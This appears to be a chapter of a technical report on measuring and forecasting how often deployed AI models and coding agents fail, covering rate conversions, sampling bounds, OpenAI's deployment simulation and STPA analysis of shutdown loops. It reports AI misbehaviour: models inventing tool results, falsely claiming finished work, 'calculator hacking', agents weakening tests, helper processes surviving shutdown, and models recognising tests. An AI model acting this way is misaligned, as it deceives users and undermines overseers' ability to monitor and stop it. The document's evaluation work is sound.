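Account-level review requires someone to keep and connect records that people may regard as private. When OpenAI detects a plan to hurt others, a small trained team reads the conversation. The team can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT conversations. Parents have no access to a teenager's conversations by default, but OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* provides for notifying them in rare cases of possible serious self-harm,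 with only the information needed to protect the teenager.

A developer can reduce the intrusion by keeping short notes or flags instead of full transcripts. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some probably contained errors. A wrong note may make the chatbot treat a user as dangerous or suicidal, and nobody can check the note once the conversation is gone.

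Another option is to leave the records with the customer. Some companies have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their conversations, so it cannot look for patterns in them later. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public beta since November, that helps these customers detect misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in their own cloud. This suits a firm worried about misuse by its own employees. It would not reveal a project divided between two firms, since neither has the other's records.

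### Claims about sessions and claims about people

The coding agent's firm can use session records to test whether the agent still follows early instructions at the end of a session. If it draws 300 of January's sessions at random, and careful reviewers find none in which the agent broke an instruction still in force, the firm can be 95% confident that this happened in fewer than 1% of January's sessions. It should sample long sessions separately, because failures are most likely in them and a random sample may contain few of them. For the same reason, a chatbot developer that has tested conversations of up to 100 messages should not extend its claim to conversations of 400.

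An assessor needs each engineer's history to support the claim that no engineer uses the agent to copy the customer database out of the company piece by piece. The history must cover the time such copying could take, so 30 days of transcripts would not rule out a copy assembled over three months. If anyone can open a second account on a public service, even a complete account history supports a claim only about accounts, because one person's activity may be spread across several.

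Transcripts alone are not enough to support a claim that a chatbot does not deepen its users' delusions. A developer can count the replies that endorse a delusion, but the transcript may not show whether the user stopped sleeping or lost a job. Moore and colleagues knew that their 18 participants had come to harm because the participants told them.

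## Converting failure rates from one unit to another

Suppose tests show that the firm's coding agent takes one harmful action in every 100,000. To work out how many sessions a day will go wrong, the firm's managers need to know how many actions a session contains and whether harmful actions tend to occur together.

### From actions to sessions

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, so the chance that it is harmless is 1 − p. If actions are independent, one harmful action makes another neither more nor less likely, and the chance that n actions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

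1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.00001, the formula gives about 0.15% for a trajectory of 150 actions and 0.3% for a session of 300. At 1,000 sessions a day, about three would contain a harmful action. When np is far below 1, as it is here, the result is almost equal to np.

The conversion also works in reverse. The firm's claim in the first section allows leaks in fewer than one in 100,000 trajectories. At 150 actions per trajectory, the agent's leak rate would have to be below one in 15 million actions.

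At one harmful action per 100,000, an agent that takes 300,000 actions a day takes three harmful ones a day on average, whether or not the failures are independent. The number of bad sessions depends on how the harmful actions cluster. If each bad session contains ten of them, perhaps because the agent misreads an instruction and keeps acting on the mistake, there are 0.3 bad sessions a day on average, or about one every three days.

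The number of bad sessions could range from one every 100 days, if every action in a bad session is harmful, to three a day, if no session contains more than one harmful action. For rare failures, assuming independence gives nearly the highest possible number of bad sessions, but it may understate how severe each one is.

### False alarms and the choice of denominator

False alarms follow the same formula. If auto mode checked every action at the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured, and its errors were independent, about 45% of 150-action trajectories and 70% of 300-action trajectories would contain at least one wrongful block.

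The software company Gusto reports far fewer interruptions. It found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story on Anthropic's Claude website. The 10% includes correct denials, so the share of sessions with a false alarm may be lower.

The two figures need not conflict, because many actions never reach the classifier. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per checked action, about 26 checked actions per session would produce a false alarm in 10% of sessions. Uneven session lengths also lower the share of sessions with a false alarm. If 900 of the coding agent's 1,000 sessions had 100 actions and the other 100 had 2,100, the average would still be 300, but the share would fall from 70% to 40%, because most of the false alarms would occur in the long sessions, several in each. False alarms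 may also cluster when an agent retries a blocked command. Gusto's engineers also do different work from the Anthropic employees whose tool calls produced the 0.4%.

Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate on 10,000 real tool calls but does not specify whether these included calls that normally skip the classifier. If they did, the rate already accounts for unchecked actions, and the gap would have to come from the other differences.

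Using the wrong denominator can cause a large error. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied seven actions, which is 0.07% of all 10,000 actions but about 1% of the 720 it reviewed. For a session of 300 actions, the first rate gives a 19% chance of at least one denial. The second rate gives the same result when applied only to the roughly 22 actions that would go to review, but applying it to all 300 would incorrectly give 95%.

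### How real failures depart from independence

A survey of long-running agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The benchmark *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this assumption with chains of dependent tasks on simulated online services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single tasks. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% (0.949²⁰) of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain's score depends on the final result and only some of the earlier steps.

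Repeated attempts at the same task avoid that problem. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 68.5% of attempts. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the model would succeed in all five attempts on 15% of tasks. It did so on 42.2%, probably because some tasks are easy for it and it fails others nearly every time. A firm whose agent behaves like this will see the same few kinds of task fail repeatedly.

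Errors can also lead to further errors within a run. In reasoning traces studied in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. If this effect lasted only one step, it would make little difference to the share of runs without errors. At these rates, about 53% of 20-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 51% if errors occurred independently at the same overall rate.

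But a mistaken belief can last much longer than one step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and no later response removed its effects. In a separate example, an agent that had to ask a colleague for a file location renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer could count this as 81 failed turns, two harmful changes to outside systems or one failed task.

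### What a clean test rules out

These calculations start from a known p, but in practice the firm has to estimate it, and a test may be too small to contain a single failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. This "rule of three" is why 300 sessions without a failure supported the previous section's claim that fewer than 1% of sessions fail.

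*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. That may be good enough for a common kind of harm. But a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59.4% chance of a clean result, so the test provides little reassurance about rarer harms.

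If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that, at this rate, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. A chatbot with the same failure rate and ten million conversations a day could fail in 300 of them.

The coding agent's firm would need 300,000 clean trajectories to support its claim about leaks. A quarter contains only 180,000, so a quarter without a leak would support a claim of no better than one leak in 60,000 trajectories. The firm would also need a judge that recognises leaks reliably. If the judge missed a fifth of them, the firm would need 375,000 clean trajectories.

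When a test does find failures, the firm should calculate an interval instead of using the rule of three. For auto mode's 17% miss rate in 52 cases, the earlier range of 9% to 30% is a 95% interval from the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, gives 7% to 28%. It relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using that theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The textbook formula can't be used at all when a test finds no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width.

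None of these intervals accounts for differences between the test and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses for one kind of misbehaviour, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. The main cause was that the simulation did not fully reproduce the real environment, and a larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected the error.

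### Why 300 actions are not 300 trials

The coding agent takes 300,000 actions a day, so at a true rate of one harmful action in 100,000, the firm would expect three a day. If actions were independent, it would see a day with no harmful actions only 5% of the time, so one clean day would be enough to conclude that the rate is lower. But if harmful actions come ten to a bad session, the firm would expect 0.3 bad sessions a day and see a clean day 74% of the time. It would then need ten clean days to reach the same conclusion.

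Statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table applies this to one clean day with 1,000 sessions of 300 actions.

| ρ within a session | Design effect | Effective number of actions | Approximate upper bound on the rate per action |
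|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 75,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 9,700 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten harmful actions per bad session correspond to a ρ of about 0.03. In the last row, each session counts as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains for perfectly correlated clusters.

The bounds in the table are approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, instead of putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials. A test with no failures also provides no information about ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The firm could estimate ρ from attempts that its safeguards blocked, or more cautiously count sessions. Even sessions may be related if the same engineer runs 20 of them on the same project.

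The loss can be severe. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance advice, contains about 45 variants of each underlying question. With a ρ of about 0.9, the design effect is about 40 and the effective sample is about 130 questions. The margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Likewise, the 1,045 runs behind the main results of *APIFlow-Bench* come from 19 models attempting the same 11 tasks five times each. The confidence intervals of all 19 models overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

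If an expert tries to break a model's safeguards with 100 prompts, choosing each after reading the previous reply, Kaur counts this as one trial because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different expert or random seed.

Kaur also describes a published result that readers cannot convert to a rate per response. Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and counted four prompts (1.2%) as harmful. The rate per response was between 0.24%, if one response per flagged prompt was harmful, and 1.2%, if all five were. This rate is more useful because users receive responses, but Anthropic did not report it.

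### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

Direct testing requires many queries when failures are very rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A model that refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 would usually pass a single test on it, but the query's elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than one the model always refuses.

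They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst queries in a much larger deployment will be. First, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line to S = 1/n predicts the score of roughly the worst query among n.

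For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 in absolute value. If we extrapolate in a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

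The chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which extends the earlier formula to queries with different risks. A few risky queries can account for most of the total, so the method does not assume that failures are spread evenly.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, the typical error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. A developer can use forecasts this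 rough to see that a failure is likely at scale, but not to establish that a rate is below one in ten million.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, but attackers change their approach when they learn what works. The line also depends on only ten queries, and a small test may contain none from the most dangerous part of the distribution. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which a developer can calculate with little compute from the model's output probabilities. For the coding agent, the firm would instead have to repeat whole tasks. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 trajectories, as many as the firm's engineers generate in 50 days.

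Other methods make rare failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then weights each output to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a harmful-output probability of about one in 10,000 for a given query.

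*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a severe behaviour without access to the model's internals. It defines stages leading up to the behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. If a tenth of prompts reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and a tenth of those reach the third, the overall probability is one in 1,000. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the result cannot be treated as a rate in real use. The paper also tests only excessively long and repetitive responses, which are much easier to score than a leak.

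### When an average rate is enough

Whether the firm needs to know about such rare failures depends on how much damage one failure can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Developers then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do serious damage before anyone can correct the system.

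Christiano also gives a formal version. Let d be the largest loss that one decision can cause, k the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of dk√T. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T. But the guarantee is useful only if dk is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy the company, the limit on total loss is too high to rule out that outcome.

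Christiano proposed the distinction for training AI systems, but it also helps a firm decide what evidence it needs. Suppose the coding agent weakens a test in 1% of its 2,000 daily trajectories, and an engineer finds and repairs each case the next morning in ten minutes. The repairs take 200 minutes a day, so halving the rate would save 100. It makes little difference which trajectories fail, so an average rate is enough, provided the reviewers find the weakened tests. Christiano points out that many small changes can still add up to a disaster if people do not understand what the system is doing.

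An average is much less useful for a leaked access key, because one leak could cost more than a year of repairs. Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do, but still numerous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly one million tool calls made through Anthropic's API were irreversible. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make many calls count for more, and the average may hide a few risky deployments. If the coding agent matched that average, it would take 2,400 irreversible actions a day, or 216,000 in a quarter.

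To keep the chance of any disaster in the quarter below 1%, the firm would need a failure rate of less than about one in 21.6 million irreversible actions. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take about 65 million independent trials without a failure.

No firm could run that many realistic tests, so firms need a limit that holds for every irreversible action. For example, a firm can remove the agent's access to the production database or require a person to approve each deletion. Removing access gives a stronger guarantee, because a person can approve the wrong deletion. The firm can also make some actions reversible. With a tested backup, it can restore a deleted folder, so an average failure rate is enough again.

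## Estimating how a deployment behaves

A deployment includes safeguards such as a tested backup or a block on the coding agent's access to the production database, and any failure rate that the firm measures depends on them. If someone restores the agent's access, the old rate no longer applies.

### What a measured rate depends on

Besides permissions, a rate depends on the model version, the prompts, the tools, the safeguards, the users and the period. A new standing instruction to finish without asking questions may lead the agent to guess more often. A new tool for publishing packages gives it another way to leak a key, and a monitor with a higher alarm threshold lets more mistakes through. If the firm opens the agent to its sales staff, their requests will probably be vaguer than the engineers', and auto mode's classifier did much worse on vague requests. Even if the firm changes nothing,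 the weeks before a product launch may involve more hurried work than the weeks it measured.

When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, the rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, according to Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. The biggest shifts in misbehaviour rates came with new models, but in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt and other settings during those weeks, so the data can't separate the effect of these adjustments from that of changes in what users asked.

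Small changes can add up to more risk without anyone deciding to accept it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to analyse how a generic AI company might run a coding agent internally. It describes how exceptions to the permission rules could accumulate, staff could remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes could outgrow the time available to review them. Each step looks reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. Replacing the model can weaken them immediately, because staff tuned the monitors to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, so they could not show that this happens in practice.

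### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation estimates a new model's behavior before release, because users would be harmed if the developer waited to count failures after release. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write a reply.

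An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody is tracking yet. For each known kind, the team sets a fixed grading instruction, and a model applies it to every reply. The share of replies flagged is the forecast for that kind. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the team grades real conversations with it the same way and compares the two rates.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex and the API, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

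For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. The team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The April forecasts are a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

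### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often a behaviour occurs had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, so half were off by at least that much. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

The simulation seems accurate, but a developer could do about as well by assuming that nothing will change. In the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the median error is about 1.5 both for the simulation and for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the preregistered test showed no overall advantage.

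The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed a lot. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change a lot, so it can't choose the better method for each one, but it can treat a forecast of a large change as a reason to investigate. The table shows two forecasts that would have been very helpful and two that would have misled the developer.

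| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI also compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that it already used in launch decisions. These are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

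Three of the five cases that separate the two methods concern extremist content. No model produced any in response to the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is a real weakness of the prompts, but the simulated rates were only one or two per 100,000, so the simulation's correct predictions in these cases probably depended on a few replies. Without the extremism cases, the simulation is right in nine out of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation is right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

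### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. When OpenAI later used conversations with GPT-5 to simulate GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI would have known about the behaviour before release if it had run the audit at the time.

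This is encouraging because the audit could find the behaviour even if none of the old conversations contained it. But it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, so the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about three in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and one success isn't enough to show that it does.

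GPT-5.4's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking, with the 21-fold error noted in the previous section. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and conversations matched those in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment or chance. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in old and new conversations within the simulation to isolate the effect of changes in what people ask. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

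The team suspects that the main fault was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. It has since fixed the mismatch. So the same weights and questions can produce a very different rate when the surrounding software differs.

### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. Replayed conversations give it fewer clues because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

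They also counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned how someone might check or grade its work. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and 62–76% of the records from two groups of alignment tests. These results support using a replay to estimate everyday misbehaviour, though a later model might spot differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Simulating an agent's tools

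Replaying an agent's work is harder because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases. These resources may have changed since the original task, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

The OpenAI team therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. If the coding agent asked to delete a folder, the second model wrote the response that the computer would have given, and nothing was deleted. To make the responses realistic, the team gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could also run some commands in the copy and return the real output.

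To test realism, the team showed a judge model the same opening of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from random guessing. The judge was GPT-5.4, the same model that imitated the tools, so a stronger or different judge might still see a difference.

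This work used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the original tasks. The forecast for GPT-5.5 was that most categories of misbehaviour would become more common. OpenAI has since started monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It could use the rates observed there to check such forecasts for customers' agents as well.

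The coding agent's firm could use the same method when its supplier offers new weights in February. It could replay its 62,000 recorded trajectories from January with the new model and simulated tools. If it found no leaks, the rule of three would support a claim of fewer than about one leak in 20,000 trajectories, provided the replay was realistic and the judge reliable. The firm's original claim was one in 100,000, so the replay could reveal a much worse model but could not confirm that the claim still held.

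### Whether outsiders can make the estimate

Private conversations are the best data for a simulation, but only the developer has them. OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use public data instead, using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. It had newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

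Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. An outsider could therefore use them to separate common problems from rare ones, but should not rely on them to choose between two similar models.

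Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll, who tested five models, found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims about finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Williams and colleagues, who tested fewer models and adjusted for zero counts, found an average error of only 2.5 across the misalignment categories, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Still, WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

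Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A more serious obstacle is that OpenAI ran the new models with the same safeguards as in ChatGPT, but an outsider using the API may get different instructions and filters, and would then be measuring a different deployment. Outsiders also cannot check the forecast afterwards, because that requires private data. For now, they have to trust that WildChat works as well for other developers' models as OpenAI found it did for its own.

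Sheahan and Carroll applied the method to 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in an earlier ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. This suggests that both methods detect real differences between models. But those differences may mostly be in ordinary faults such as invented facts, so the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

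### What a replay leaves out

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In OpenAI's experiments, the simulation method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rarer failures, because testers can try to cause a particular disaster instead of waiting for it to happen by chance.

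Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. Suppose the coding agent's January model could repair small bugs but the February model can redesign a payment system. The January records contain only small bugs, because the engineers had learned not to ask for more. A replay would show how the new model repairs bugs, but the firm would learn how it handles redesigns only when someone requested one. Adding a new tool creates the same problem. The GPT-5 models in OpenAI's study followed one another within months and served similar purposes, so the study's results don't show how well the method would work for a bigger change between models.

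Users also adapt within a conversation. The replay produces only one reply, so it misses cases where a more agreeable model encourages a user to go further in the next message. Williams and colleagues report that early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be because their graders look for faults in single replies. Later turns matter more for harm that builds up gradually, such as a growing delusion.

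The firm can reduce these risks by introducing a new model in stages. It might give the February model to 20 volunteer engineers for two weeks, with the old permissions, and grade what they do with it. Those records would include the new requests missing from January's records, though the volunteers may be more careful than the rest of the staff.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

A replay does not show how people respond to a failure. A deployment can cause harm because an alert reached the wrong person or nobody had the authority to stop the agent, and neither problem appears in a model's replies. Engineers in aviation and other high-hazard industries look for such problems with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. These failures can happen even when every part works as designed.

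*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who controls what, asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally works out what could cause each unsafe action.

The coding agent's firm could analyse its stop command in this way. The loss is that outsiders obtain the firm's secrets, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the network. The controller is the security team, and its control action is to shut the agent down. Its feedback is an alert from a monitor that reads transcripts. STPA has the analyst consider four ways in which the shutdown could be unsafe:

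- The team does not shut the agent down during a leak.
- The team shuts it down when there is no leak, and interrupts work that people depend on.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down for longer than necessary.

In Mylius's late-shutdown scenario, the team knows about the attempted leak but hesitates because the company wants the research finished. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and everyone persuades themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The agent keeps running and the leak succeeds. The monitor detected the attempt, so testing its false-negative rate would not have revealed the problem.

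The alert itself may also come too late. Carlucci and colleagues found that, where public documents give a figure, a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. For a stop command to prevent harm, the firm needs

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm),

where each term on the left is the time that step takes, and t(harm) is the time between the first detectable sign and the damage. Suppose the coding agent acts every ten seconds, so a trajectory of 150 actions takes 25 minutes. The agent opens a credentials file five minutes into the task and sends the key out five minutes later, so t(harm) is five minutes. The task ends at minute 25 and a reviewer sees the alert at minute 55. Detection alone has taken 50 minutes, ten times as long as the firm had.

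Hiring a faster reviewer would not close a gap of that size. The firm could hold outgoing messages until a check is complete, which increases t(harm), or let the monitor stop the agent automatically. It could also give the person on duty written authority to shut the agent down without asking a manager. The shutdown command also has to work, and in one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, helper processes started by the agent keep running after the agent has stopped. The firm can test the whole loop by staging a harmless leak and timing the response.

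The analysis can also produce rules for software to enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment, and reveals the reason in an email to the user's coworkers. From this loss of privacy, the paper derives a rule that no email may contain information private to anyone other than its recipients. A program then searched all short sequences of tool calls in a simplified model of the system, and quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. The result holds for the agent's three tools, so adding a fourth would require a new analysis.

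STPA does not produce a failure rate, and different analysts may find different hazards in the same system. Finding a scenario also does not show that it is likely. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and chose not to rank them because no public data would support a ranking. STPA is useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to measure. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot studied ordinary service reliability, so the case for a similar benefit in AI systems still rests largely on analogy.

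### Upstream and downstream safety

STPA comes from a tradition that studies a system in the setting where people use it, whereas most AI developers start with the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the first approach downstream safety and the second upstream safety. Upstream work uses capability tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour to find out what a general-purpose model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Downstream work starts with a particular use, identifies what could hurt people there, and traces the possible causes.

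The main example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Tests of the robot alone would not show which safeguard it needs.

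McDermid and colleagues point out that attacks on AI models' safeguards sometimes succeed in tens of percent of attempts, while safety engineers in other fields may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether the higher figure is acceptable depends on what a successful attack would let the attacker do. An attack on a coding agent that can only edit a copy of a website's colour scheme may only waste an afternoon's work, but if the agent can publish software that hospitals install automatically, even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

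Some engineers try to avoid this dependence by analysing a part for every possible use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because a manufacturer might put one on each wheel, put one on the rear axle, or use some other combination. A language model has far more possible uses. Downstream analysis alone would not be enough either, because the coding agent's firm has no practical way to test whether the model could help build a weapon. Established methods for tracing failures also need a visible design, which the weights do not provide.

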